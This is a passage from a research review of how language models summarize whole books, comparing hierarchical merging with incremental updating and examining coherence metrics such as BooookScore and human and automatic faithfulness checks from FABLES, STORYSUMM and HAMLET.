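| 175B model, first subtree training, one level below the top | 21.6 |
| 175B model, full tree training, one level below the top | 21.0 |
| 175B model, full tree training, final summary | 18.5 |
| 6B model, full tree training, one level below the top | 17.0 |

The other measures put the four rows in the same order. For the same model, the final merge lowered the score by about 2.6 points. That must be at least partly because the final summary is shorter. On BookSum, the joined lower-level summaries of the 175B full-tree model averaged 719 tokens, while typical final summaries were much closer to 192. For *Romeo and Juliet*, Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives 692 words at the lower level and 116 in the final summary. A text a sixth as long will contain the answers to fewer questions however carefully someone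 shortens it, so a loss of 2.6 points is arguably quite small. Wu and colleagues didn't compare the final summary with a lower-level text cut to the same length, which would have been a fairer test of the merge.

In the last row, the small model's longer, less processed summaries supported worse answers than the large model's final summary, so the difference between the two models mattered more on this test than the final merge.

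Both levels scored well below the best earlier system in the paper's comparison, which retrieved passages from the original text and scored 32.0. OpenAI amended its original claim about NarrativeQA after learning of prior work with better results. The systems differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of source access, but using a summary written without knowing the questions clearly worked less well than searching the book.

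### The labelers' list of faults

Wu and colleagues list the problems that labelers reported, roughly in order of frequency and severity:

1. The model confused characters, credited people with other people's actions and got relationships wrong. It sometimes gave the protagonist the name of a minor character, or even of the author.
2. It picked out disjointed, unimportant details and missed the essence of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. In fantasy and science fiction, it failed to work in key facts about the invented world.
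3. It stayed with specific events and rarely described a character's state of mind, the author's intent or a long chain of events as a single development.
4. It focused more on earlier material.
5. It handled scene changes and flashbacks badly.
6. Occasionally it chose a quotation that misrepresented a character, such as someone hiding their identity by acting like someone else.

No counts support the list, and because it ranks faults by both frequency and severity, a rare but serious fault could appear below a common, milder one. The first and fifth faults are what one would expect when a model reads a book in fragments. The second and third are harder to attribute. A weak model could miss the point of a book even after reading it in full, and the very limited space for the final summary could also have contributed.

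The fourth is peculiar, because a tree passes every part of the book up to the final summary in a similar way. One possible cause is the training, which began with the openings of books. The summaries also worsened later in the tree computation, which may have left less usable material from the later chapters. Current models that read a whole novel in one call tend to emphasize the ending instead. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, matched summary sentences to chapters for 150 novels averaging 147,173 tokens and found that most of nine models emphasized endings more than Wikipedia's human-written summaries did. Models emphasized endings more when given the full text than when given only the title and author. So uneven coverage alone doesn't show that a summary was written in stages.

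Wu and colleagues also complain more generally that the summaries often read as a list of events. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) examined this more closely in *SNaC*, where annotators marked coherence errors in the summaries one level below the top. They found about 30 errors per summary of roughly 35 to 40 sentences. These figures include film script summaries from a second system. Most errors involved characters who appear without introduction, references to things the summary never mentioned, or abrupt changes of scene. One summary of *A Tale of Two Cities* describes Miss Manette's journey, then jumps in the next paragraph to the trial of a Mr. Darnay without explaining who he is or what became of her. Some of the abrupt changes may come from joining separate summaries end to end, and a final merge might have smoothed or removed them.

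Goyal and colleagues also found reasons to be cautious about overall coherence ratings. When three annotators scored whole summaries from 1 to 5, their agreement was only 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.59 on whether a particular sentence contained a coherence error. The overall scores also correlated slightly more strongly with grammar errors and repetition than with gaps in the story. Wu and colleagues' labelers had more training and rated shorter texts, so their scores may well be better, but a single number is still a crude measure of coherence.

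### Without a one-pass comparison

Wu and colleagues had no one-pass model summaries to compare with the tree's. A novel didn't fit in GPT-3's context window, and they thought that training a model end to end on whole books would probably have been infeasible with simple methods. The labelers' summaries can't replace that comparison, because people wrote them after reading the entire book. Their advantage therefore reflects both the benefit of seeing everything at once and the difference between a human reader and GPT-3.

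Nearly all the comparisons within the study use the same tree with different models. The 175B model trained with reinforcement learning clearly beat the one trained only on demonstrations, which filled one summary of *Dear Edward* with the same sentence about a boy in the wreckage. The improvement was smaller for the 6B model. Since a better model writes better summaries within the same structure, staging can't fully explain the poor average ratings. The results don't show how much of the remaining gap an even better model could close.

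Shifting the chunk boundaries comes closest to testing the effect of staging, because the model and the book stay the same. The resulting summaries varied significantly, so where the program divides a novel can affect what the final summary contains. A one-pass summary doesn't have this source of variation. But the different summaries could be equally good, and a model reading the whole book might vary just as much after some other trivial change to its prompt.

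## Counting coherence errors: hierarchical merging against incremental updating

Wu and colleagues summarized every book with a tree, so their ratings could not show whether another way of dividing the work was better. In 2023 Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize each of their 100 recent books twice, once by hierarchical merging and once by incremental updating, and counted the places where the summaries confused a reader. In this first experiment they used chunks of 4,096 tokens and allowed summaries of up to 1,200 tokens. A book of average length yields 47 chunks, so incremental updating revises its running summary 46 times.

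### Readers without the book

Four annotators with long experience proofreading English read the summaries without the books. They highlighted each passage that confused them and wrote one or more questions about it, such as "What happened to Caeli?" Annotating the 200 summaries took about 100 hours and cost $3,000. Just reading the 100 books once would have taken about 1,200 hours at the pace of Wu and colleagues' raters.

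The annotators marked 840 errors in the incremental summaries and 353 in the merged ones. Each annotator had a separate set of 25 books, so one unusually strict annotator would presumably have raised both counts. If the same person read both summaries of a book, the first would explain things that the second left unclear, which slightly complicates the comparison.

Some weeks later, Chang and colleagues asked the same four people to judge marks on books they had not annotated. The judges could agree that a passage was confusing and the question apt, agree only that the passage was confusing, or disagree. They upheld 79.7% of the marks, counting partial agreement as agreement. Seeing the original question may have made them more inclined to find a passage confusing, but they still rejected about one mark in five, so what counts as confusing is partly subjective.

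This check measures precision, the share of marks that are correct. Nobody measured recall, the share of confusing passages that the annotators caught, because only one person marked each summary. Chang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which annotators of machine-written text overlooked many errors, so the true counts are probably higher than 840 and 353. The ratio between the two counts would stay the same if annotators missed the same share of errors in both kinds of summary.

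### Eight types of error

Chang and colleagues sorted the marks into eight types. Most of the examples below come from summaries of a novel whose hero is called Proctor. The last two columns give marks per 100 sentences.

| Error type | Example and the annotator's question | Incremental | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A mysterious man introduces Proctor to "Arrivalism". Who is the man? | 7.30 | 3.71 |
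| Event omission | Watchmen capture Proctor on a mission to find Caeli. What happened to Caeli? | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Causal omission | Proctor asks Callista about an investigation. Why would she know about it? | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Discontinuity | The story jumps to Thea's life in a new settlement. Why the shift to her? | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Duplication | A school's need for a new roof comes up twice. Why? | 2.12 | 1.18 |
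| Salience | A father flees, and a chase follows on the pier. Why does this matter? | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | Proctor marries his brother to Cynthia, who is his mother. How can a mother and son marry? | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | Deborah is heartbroken "despite" her love for a man. Surely it is because of it? | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| All types | | 21.86 | 12.70 |

"Omission" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of this report. A summary has an entity omission if it mentions Ruth Pell's brother Dennis without explaining who he is. Leaving him out entirely is a gap in coverage but doesn't count as an omission here, because a reader without the book has no reason to ask about him. The three omission types account for 7.1 of the 9.2 points between the two totals, so most of merging's advantage comes from leaving fewer references unexplained.

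Merging did better on every error type except inconsistency, where its rate was 1.03, against 0.97 for incremental updating. That difference amounts to fewer than two marks across all the merged summaries, which is too few to show that merging causes more contradictions. Still, merging has no advantage on inconsistency, the type closest to faithfulness. If a summary says that Cynthia is Proctor's mother and Malcolm is his brother, and then has Cynthia and Malcolm marry, it has probably got at least one relationship wrong, but an annotator without the book can't tell which.

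Both totals are far below the roughly 80 errors per 100 sentences that Goyal and colleagues found in older summaries. The annotation methods differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but GPT-4's summaries clearly confused readers less than those from earlier systems.

### Checking the gap between 840 and 353

The raw counts differ by a factor of 2.4 and the rates by a factor of 1.7, so the incremental summaries must contain more sentences. Dividing each count by its rate recovers the number:

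840 / 0.2186 ≈ 3,840 sentences, or about 38 per summary

353 / 0.1270 ≈ 2,780 sentences, or about 28 per summary

This estimate assumes that every mark fits one of the eight types. Chang and colleagues say only that the types cover the vast majority, so the true sentence counts may be a little lower. Two other figures from the paper support the estimate. Chang and colleagues later had GPT-4 check these summaries one sentence per call, at an estimated cost of $798 for the incremental set and $566 for the merged set. The ratio of these costs, 1.41, is close to the ratio of the sentence counts, 1.38. The paper also reports that 17.9% of incremental sentences and 10.6% of merged ones contained at least one human mark. These shares are somewhat lower than the rates in the table, as expected, because a sentence can have two marks.

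If the incremental summaries had the same error rate as the merged ones, their 3,840 sentences would contain about 488 marks. The extra sentences therefore account for about 135 of the 487 additional marks, a little over a quarter, and the higher error rate accounts for the rest.

Counting errors per sentence also has a weakness, because sentences vary in length. In a second set of GPT-4 summaries, made from 2,048-token chunks, the incremental summaries averaged 805 tokens and the merged ones 779, a difference of only 3%. Yet scoring the incremental set cost 36% more, which suggests that it had about a third more sentences and that they were shorter. Merging produced fewer coherence errors whether they are counted per sentence or per word, but if the annotated summaries followed the same pattern, the gap per word would be closer to the raw factor of 2.4 than to the per-sentence factor of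 1.7.

### The BooookScore metric

Annotating 100 summaries by hand cost $1,500, so Chang and colleagues automated the task. Their metric, BooookScore, is the share of sentences in a summary in which a language model finds nothing confusing. For a summary S with sentences s₁ to sₙ,

BooookScore(S) = (1/n) × Σᵢ [LLM(E, S, sᵢ) = "No confusion"]

The square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. E is a prompt that defines the eight error types and includes two full summaries with 42 annotated sentences as examples. GPT-4 receives the prompt, the whole summary and one target sentence, and either reports no confusion or writes a question and names an error type. Chang and colleagues average the scores of a system's summaries and report the result on a scale from 0 to 100. They also tried having GPT-4 annotate a whole summary in one call, but this produced too many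 trivial questions.

For example, here is a short summary of the invented novel:

> Ruth Pell, a harbour pilot, loses her licence after a ferry runs aground. Dennis brings her a letter. She discovers that her brother faked the depth charts. At the inquiry she testifies against him. She gets her licence back.

Suppose GPT-4 labels the second sentence confusing and generates two questions, about who Dennis is and what the letter contains. The sentence still counts only once, so four of the five sentences pass and the score is 80.

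Either explaining Dennis and the letter or deleting the sentence would raise that score to 100, even though deleting it would tell the reader less about the book.

The score also wouldn't fall if the summary falsely ended with Ruth keeping silent at the inquiry, because GPT-4 scores the summary without access to the book. On the UMass Amherst NLP group's *book summarization* page, the researchers call their exclusive focus on coherence a major limitation. The problem also arises with real summaries. GPT-4's merged summaries scored 89.1 for coherence with 2,048-token chunks, but when Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) evaluated such summaries for a different set of books in *FABLES*, people who had read the books judged only 78% of the claims faithful.

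The score also counts all errors equally, so a stray detail about a letter lowers it as much as an incomprehensible ending. Chang and colleagues considered weighting errors by severity but thought this too subjective, since annotators often disagree about which problems are serious. Their reason is fair, but without weights, two summaries with the same score can differ a good deal in how hard they are to follow.

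### How well GPT-4 replaces the annotators

Chang and colleagues mixed the coherence errors marked by GPT-4 with those marked by people and hid the source of each. The judges upheld 78.2% of GPT-4's marks and 79.7% of the human ones. The average scores were also close. Incremental summaries scored 82.1 with human marks and 82.4 with GPT-4's, while merged summaries scored 89.4 and 90.8.

This is good evidence that the metric can compare the two procedures when GPT-4 is the summarizer. It is weaker evidence that the metric judges individual sentences correctly, since two averages can match even if GPT-4 and the annotators flag different sentences. GPT-4 labeled more errors as omissions than people did, and fewer as duplication or language errors, so its counts by type are less reliable than its totals. Recall is again unmeasured, and a type of confusion that GPT-4 rarely flags would barely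 lower any system's score.

GPT-4 may also score its own summaries too highly. Claude 2 still got the highest score for hierarchical merging, but any such bias could have narrowed its lead over GPT-4. The error types come only from GPT-4's summaries, and a weaker model may make other kinds of mistakes.

To estimate the sampling error, Chang and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 scores at random, with replacement, from one set of incremental summaries. The samples' averages had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so a difference of one or two points between systems is weak evidence that either is better. They also found no visible relation between a summary's length and its score in that set, which is some evidence that longer summaries are not at a disadvantage.

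Two older metrics that need no reference summary were much less useful. BLANC measures how much a summary helps a model fill in words blanked out of the source, and SUPERT measures how close the summary is in meaning to passages drawn from the source. Both gave every model nearly the same score, and both gave Claude 2's long-chunk summaries lower scores than GPT-3.5's, which contradicts what Chang and colleagues saw when they read the summaries.

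### Scores by model and chunk size

For the main comparison, Chang and colleagues used 2,048-token chunks and a 900-token limit to include models with small context windows. Before scoring, they had GPT-4 clean the summaries of most models, removing phrases such as "in this section" and anything drawn from non-narrative parts of the book. The scored texts were therefore somewhat cleaner than what the procedures produced.

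| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Merging | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Inst | 2,048 | 72.4 | – |

With short chunks, every model that could use both methods wrote more coherent summaries by merging than by incremental updating. The gap is 6.6 points for GPT-4, 12.5 for Claude 2 and about 17 for GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Length doesn't explain the gaps for GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, because their incrementally updated summaries were shorter than their merged ones. LLaMA 2 could not do incremental updating. It copied text from the chunks until it reached the length limit, then did not follow the instruction to compress.

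Chang and colleagues think incremental updating does worse because its instructions are harder. At each update, the model must choose what to take from the new chunk and what to discard, and perhaps reorganize the whole summary, while a merge step only has to combine a few short texts. The large losses for GPT-3.5 and Mixtral fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler idea that each rewrite does some damage and weaker models do more of it.

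The chunk-size result is the most informative about whether errors accumulate. When Chang and colleagues raised Claude 2's chunk size from 2,048 to 88,000 tokens, a book of average length took three chunks instead of 93, and two updates instead of 92. The model's score for incremental updating rose from 78.6 to 90.9, as the share of confusing sentences fell from 21.4% to 9.1%.

Longer chunks also let the model see far more of the story at once. The merging scores help separate this effect from that of fewer rewritings. With 88,000-token chunks, Claude 2's leaf summaries also drew on much more context, but its merging score only fell from 91.1 to 90.3, which is within sampling error. So more context does little for coherence on its own, and the improvement in the running summaries probably comes mostly from fewer updates and compressions. This isn't conclusive, since context might matter more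 when a model has to fit new material into an existing summary.

Hierarchical merging did not become more coherent when the number of leaf summaries fell from 93 to three, although this removed nearly all the merging. Either merge steps add few coherence errors, or a model reading 88,000 tokens at a time makes about as many new ones as it avoids. With chunks this large, the two procedures are also nearly the same. Merging combines three summaries once, while incremental updating revises one summary twice, and their final scores differ by only 0.6 points.

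GPT-4's results complicate the idea that errors accumulate with each update. Its incremental summaries scored 82.4 with 4,096-token chunks and 82.5 with 2,048-token chunks, although the larger chunks halve the number of updates. Chang and colleagues warn against comparing these sets directly because the length limit also changed. But if damage grew steadily with every update, halving the updates should have made a visible difference. A running summary may instead settle into a steady state, in which each update adds a few unexplained references and removes about as many old ones. Cutting the updates from 92 to 46 would then matter little, but with only two updates the summary would never reach that state.

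A summary made from long chunks can also score well on coherence while leaving out much of the book. Claude 2's long-chunk summary of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of one family, omitted the entire story of the first generation and concentrated on the end of the book. A reader who doesn't know the novel won't notice the omission, so it doesn't lower the score. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 padded their summaries with vague sentences about the characters' resilience and determination. Such sentences seldom leave a reader asking who or why, so they would probably also be counted as free of errors.

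### Detail against coherence

Chang and colleagues also asked the four annotators to compare the two GPT-4 summaries of each book directly, in random order and without knowing which procedure had produced which.

| Preference, out of 100 pairs | Incremental | Merging | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 83 | 11 | 6 |
| Structure and pacing | 35 | 59 | 6 |
| Logic and understandability | 38 | 53 | 9 |
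| Overall | 44 | 54 | 2 |

The annotators overwhelmingly found the incremental summaries more detailed and more often thought the merged ones were better organized. Overall, they preferred the merged summary in 54 pairs and the incremental one in 44. Tossing a fair coin for each of these 98 decided pairs would produce a gap at least as large more than a third of the time. Some annotators knowingly chose the more detailed summary even though it was less coherent. Chang and colleagues conclude that these preferences are highly subjective and don't track BooookScore.

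The preference for detail raises some doubt about whether error counts measure how much damage each method does. A summary that mentions more people and events in the same space has less room to explain each of them. Some of the extra omissions in the incremental summaries may therefore come from including a character that the merged summary dropped entirely. The merged summary would then have fewer errors because the character was lost at an earlier stage, leaving no visible gap to count. Measuring how much of merging's advantage comes from this would require annotators who know the books.

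People face the same trade-off when they write summaries under a tight limit. For *CNNSum*, a collection of summaries of Chinese novels, Wei, Yan and colleagues (2025) had experts combine chapter synopses into summaries of at most 500 or 600 words. They told the experts to stick to plot and avoid commentary, and accepted some loss of coherence in return for more information per word. That may well be the right choice for readers who want to find out what happens in a book, but it would lower a summary's coherence score.

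### Newer models

All the models in Chang and colleagues' comparison date from 2023. There appear to be no published BooookScores for models from 2025 and 2026, so we don't yet know how much scores have changed. A paper that mentions BooookScore may not be using the metric. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025), for example, lists a "BooookScore method" run with the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, but it uses that name for hierarchical merging with 2,048-token chunks, not for the metric.

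Researchers have mostly measured other things. Wei and colleagues scored newer models by how much their summaries overlapped with the experts' and then read the outputs for faults. They found that GPT-4o tended to add subjective commentary that made its summaries vague, much like the earlier GPT-4's remarks about resilience. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can detect false statements in summaries of novels. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) includes human ratings of coherence, but its guidelines define coherence as surface readability and linguistic quality, so a well-written sentence that mentions Dennis without explaining who he is could get full marks.

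When the metric is run on a current model, the choice of judge can affect the score. The software that Chang and colleagues released lets the user choose the judge, and a version added in 2024 scores sentences in batches with a different prompt. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared summaries written from the text of a book with summaries written from memory. The two judges generally agreed about which summaries were better, but GPT-4.1 rated those written from memory more favourably than Gemini did. A score of 95 from a new judge would therefore not be directly comparable with GPT-4's 89.1 from 2023.

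The remedy is straightforward because the metric doesn't require the books. Chang and colleagues published all of their 2023 summaries, so a researcher could score those and a new model's summaries with the same judge and prompt. Even then, the best systems of 2023 already scored about 90, and human judges rejected roughly a fifth of the errors GPT-4 marked. That leaves perhaps seven or eight points of real confusion for a better model to remove.

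## Checking claims against the book: readers' verdicts and automatic raters

A summary with a false ending can get a perfect BooookScore, because the metric is computed without the book. Detecting a false ending takes someone who knows the story, and researchers have mostly avoided the expense. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers on summarizing long texts and found that 73% included no human evaluation of model-written summaries. They also found that people give more consistent faithfulness scores when they judge smaller units, such as single clauses. In one case, using finer units cut the standard deviation between annotators' scores from 18.5 to 6.8.

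Kim and colleagues applied this approach to whole books. FABLES, the dataset they released in 2024, contains readers' verdicts on 3,158 atomic claims from 130 summaries.

### Annotators who had already read the books

Kim and colleagues avoided paying people to read novels by finding people who had already read some. They recruited 14 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, asked which recent books they had read, and bought 26 of those books, which averaged 121,000 tokens and included one history, David Grann's *The Wager*. They wanted books from 2023 or 2024, which the models were unlikely to know, although two of the 26 came out earlier. This precaution matters because models can summarize some famous books well from memory. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* found that summaries of famous books were better overall when written from the full text, but that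 summaries written from memory often won for a few, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*.

Five models summarized every book by hierarchical merging. GPT-4 then split each summary into about 24 atomic claims and replaced pronouns with names, so that each claim made sense on its own. Kim and colleagues checked 100 of these claims and traced all of them to the summaries. A separate check of 20 summaries showed that GPT-4 had skipped 3.8% of the sentences, mostly generic ones about danger and intrigue.

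The annotators labeled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partially supported or impossible to verify. They gave reasons and quoted evidence where they could, with a searchable copy of the book beside the claims. A single annotator judged all five summaries of each book, which took about 11 hours and paid $200 per book. The dataset cost $5,200, or $40 per summary.

For two of the books, a second reader labeled the same 115 claims and agreed with the first on 91.3% of them. This figure overstates their reliability, because two people who both answer "faithful" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual annotators were also consistent from one summary to another. In five books, Kim and colleagues found 46 claims in the first summary an annotator read that had an equivalent in the last one, and the annotator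 gave both versions the same label every time.

### How many claims were true

| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful | Unfaithful | Partial support | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 2.1% | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 4.6% | 16.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 7.6% | 12.1% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 11.3% | 13.1% | 4.1% |
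| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 11.5% | 17.2% | 2.7% |

Claude 3 Opus did much better than the rest, but its row covers only 24 books because it refused to carry out a merge for the other two. For *The Guest*, one of the two input summaries described the novel and the other only described its excerpt as a table of contents or metadata, so Claude replied that the two did not belong to the same story. The annotators still labeled the claims that GPT-4 extracted from these replies. With those claims included, Kim and colleagues' counts give Claude 88.9% faithful and 3.9% unfaithful claims, still the best result. Leaving the refusals out makes sense for ranking models, but they are also clear failures of the merging procedure, since the merge step discarded a summary of the novel that already existed one level down.

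Kim and colleagues report in one place that four of the 130 summaries contained only faithful claims, and in another that five did. In the worst summary, two-thirds of the claims were wrong or partly wrong. Two of the four fully faithful summaries came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is surprising because it wrote only 26 summaries. If each of its claims had an independent 71.5% chance of being faithful, a summary with 23 claims would be fully faithful about once in 2,000 attempts. So the errors must be concentrated in some summaries, leaving others nearly free of them. One early misreading that leads to several false claims would produce this pattern, but so would differences between books or a few lenient annotators.

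### What the false claims were about

Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the 247 unfaithful claims by subject, leaving out 42 that would have needed clarification from the annotators.

| Type of claim | Share | Example | The annotator's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of a character or relationship | 38.6% | Roman's father presses him to join the family business | The father bribes people to get Roman his dream job |
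| Event | 31.5% | Patricia confronts June about a stolen manuscript | She never does |
| Cause or effect | 11.2% | Alan becomes a suspect because the murders are so meticulous | He is a suspect because he abused Lilly |
| High-level description | 11.2% | The story is non-linear, with flashbacks | It is largely linear |
| Introspection | 7.5% | June admires Athena when they meet | Nothing in the book shows this |

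The largest group of errors fits the complaint that Wu and colleagues' labelers put first in 2021, which was that the model confused characters and got their relationships wrong. Merging summaries could cause such errors, but so could misreading a single chunk.

Rejecting 50.2% of the claims required indirect reasoning, which means combining several facts or recognizing that nothing in the book supports the claim. For example, one summary says that Alex and Jack bond over their shared experiences. The annotator objected that they have none, because Jack grew up in a wealthy home and Alex clearly doesn't live that way. No single sentence in the novel settles this. One passage was enough to refute another 36.8%, and the rest required subjective judgment or information from outside the book, such as the order of the books in a series.

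### Omissions, chronology and endings

The annotators also wrote a general comment on each set of claims, and Kim and colleagues counted the complaints.

| Model | Any omission | Missing key events | Chronology errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 52.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.8% | 57.7% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4 | 65.4% | 38.5% | 46.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.6% | 65.4% | 50.0% |
| Mixtral | 65.4% | 38.5% | 61.5% |

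These figures are shares of summaries, and are probably underestimates because the annotators were not asked to list every fault. Chronology errors were less common in the two models with long chunks. This would make sense if merging separate summaries scrambles the order of events, but these may also just be better models that handle chronology better. Omissions don't follow chunk size. Annotators complained about missing material more often with GPT-4 Turbo than with GPT-4, even though GPT-4 Turbo read much longer chunks.

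The two long-chunk models also tended to overemphasize endings. Annotators made this complaint about at least 20% of Claude's summaries and 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's. Only one of the 26 books is longer than 180,000 tokens, so Claude could usually read all or nearly all of a story in one call. Merging is therefore an unlikely cause of its emphasis on endings, which resembles what Hicke and colleagues found in one-pass summaries.

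Pages that aren't part of the story also caused problems. Kim and colleagues left acknowledgments, author biographies and similar pages in the files, and the last chunk of a book sometimes contained nothing else. A model given only this material still has to summarize it, and a later merge step without access to the book's text may treat that summary as part of the plot. The extra pages influenced between 19% and 35% of summaries for every model except Claude. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's summary of the fantasy romance *Six Scorched Roses* introduces an Instagram influencer, a TikTok creator and two other modern city-dwellers. None of them is in the story, but the book mentions the author's social media accounts at the end.

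### GPT-4 with short chunks and GPT-4 Turbo with long ones

Kim and colleagues used hierarchical merging for every summary, with no one-pass or incrementally updated summaries for comparison, so their results can't show how much merging contributes to the errors. Chunk size also varied with the model. Claude 3 Opus may have done best because it read 180,000 tokens at a time, because it was the best model, or for both reasons.

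GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo come closest to a useful comparison because they are related OpenAI models. GPT-4 summarized a book of average length in about 60 chunks of 2,048 tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo, with 100,000-token chunks, needed only two, and just one for five of the 26 books. The shares of faithful claims were almost equal, at 78.2% and 77.6%, and GPT-4 had fewer unfaithful claims, at 4.6% against 7.6%. GPT-4 should have done much worse if merging badly damaged faithfulness.

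This is weak evidence against the idea that merging is the main source of false claims, because the two models differ in training as well as chunk size. GPT-4 Turbo may be the less careful summarizer, in which case it might have done even worse with 60 leaves. It may also embellish more, since about 41% of its unfaithful claims were unsupported by the book rather than contradicted by it, compared with 24% of GPT-4's.

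The gap in unfaithful claims is also fragile because it comes from only 31 of 682 claims for GPT-4 and 43 of 563 for GPT-4 Turbo. Errors cluster, so a couple of bad summaries like the one with the influencers could account for most of it. If partially supported claims also count as errors, the gap disappears, with error rates of 20.5% for GPT-4 and 19.7% for GPT-4 Turbo. A proper test would have one model summarize the same books with both chunk sizes and the same readers check the results.

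### Asking a model to check each claim

Human checking at $40 per summary is too expensive to repeat for every new model or procedure. Kim and colleagues therefore tested whether language models could check the claims instead. They used the 723 claims that annotators had labeled either faithful (654) or unfaithful (69) in summaries of seven books, each under 125,000 tokens. The checking model received a claim and some evidence and had to answer true or false.

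The best checker was Claude 3 Opus with the whole book in its prompt. It flagged 72 claims as false, of which the annotators had labeled 41 unfaithful. The F1 score combines precision (here, the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of unfaithful claims flagged), and it is high only when both are high:

precision = 41/72 = 0.57

recall = 41/69 = 0.59

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.58

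Accuracy would be a misleading measure here. Claude agreed with the annotators on 91.8% of the claims, but a checker that marked every claim true would have scored 90.5% without finding any errors.

| Evidence in the prompt | Checking model | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.17 |
| Five short passages found by keyword search | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.25 |
| The annotator's quotations | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 |
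| The whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.39 |
| The whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 |

The annotators' own quotations may have given poor results because they refer to people as "he" and "she" and rely on context from other chapters, which only someone who has read the novel would have. Giving the model the whole book provides that context, but the model then has to find the relevant passages. Three-quarters of the false claims that Claude missed required indirect reasoning.

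Checking was also expensive at the time. Kim and colleagues spent about $1,070 on Claude's 723 verdicts, or roughly $1.50 per claim, compared with about $1.65 per claim for the human annotations.

A checker that makes many individual mistakes could still be good enough for comparing methods, which requires only accurate averages. Overall, Claude flagged 10.0% of the claims, close to the 9.5% that the annotators had rejected. But it was less accurate for individual summarizers. On these seven books, the annotators rejected 6.7% of GPT-4's claims and 13.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's, while Claude flagged 11.7% and 10.5%, respectively. An experimenter who relied on Claude would have concluded that GPT-4 was slightly less faithful than GPT-4 Turbo, when the annotators had found it clearly more faithful. Comparing ways of summarizing a book requires measuring differences this small.

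### Errors that agreeing annotators miss

All these scores depend on the annotators' labels being correct. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *STORYSUMM*, using 96 model-written summaries of 32 short stories from Reddit. The stories average under 800 words, so an annotator could read a whole story before judging its summaries.

Subbiah and colleagues first had three Upwork workers judge every sentence of the summaries. The workers' agreement was nearly perfect (kappa = 0.85), and their labels made 63.5% of the summaries faithful. Three of the researchers then judged the summaries and discussed their disagreements. They found 19 unfaithful summaries that the workers had passed, and missed 11 that the workers had caught. In a third round, GPT-4 suggested possible errors and new workers decided which were real. This found more errors, but some of those the workers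 accepted weren't real, and the researchers removed them by hand. After merging all three methods, the researchers concluded that only 37.5% of the summaries were faithful. The first group of workers had identified 35 of the 60 unfaithful ones.

The missed errors were often small. In one story, a man turns down a woman and his husband then insults her, but in the summary the same man does both. Only the third method caught this. Other missed errors were more serious. In one summary, the narrator dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day, but in the story he lures a woman over to kill her and eat her heart.

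The share of summaries that pass also depends on who checks them. In a preliminary test, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for hiring people to do small online tasks, passed 97% of the summaries, while Upwork workers passed 64% and the researchers passed 45%.

Kim and colleagues' figures are therefore probably too favorable to the models. Their 91.3% agreement doesn't rule this out, because two readers can overlook the same error. The size of the effect is hard to estimate. The annotators judged claims individually and spent a long time on them, which should have helped them catch errors, but they were checking against novels they had finished some time earlier. If they missed errors at similar rates for every model, the ranking would still be correct, but the percentages would be too high. Some of the 31 claims that the annotators marked as faithful and Claude 3 Opus flagged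 as unfaithful may also have been real errors.

Subbiah and colleagues also tested automatic checkers. The best one used Kim and colleagues' approach, with GPT-4 judging each claim separately, and reached a balanced accuracy of 65% against the merged labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a checker labels faithful and the share of unfaithful summaries that it labels unfaithful, so guessing gives 50%. An 800-word story takes up a tiny part of GPT-4's context window, so length isn't the only thing that makes fiction hard to check.

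### Checking against a single passage

A result from Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) looks much more encouraging. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, their system, HAMLET, matched human experts' verdicts on faithfulness 91.6% of the time.

HAMLET cuts each of 16 recent novels into chunks of about 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o lists the key facts in a chunk and writes a question that the chunk can answer. The model under test then reads the whole book and answers the question with a short summary. GPT-4o checks every sentence of this summary against only the chunk that the question came from.

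The last step explains most of the success. When Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o use an existing method to check faithfulness against the full text, it agreed with the experts only 52.9% of the time. Supplying the right 4,000 tokens removes the need to search a novel for evidence. But in an ordinary book summary, nobody knows in advance which passage a claim came from, and it may have come from several. To check that Ruth Pell testifies against the brother who faked the depth charts, a model would need both the chapter about the inquiry and the one in which she discovers the fraud.

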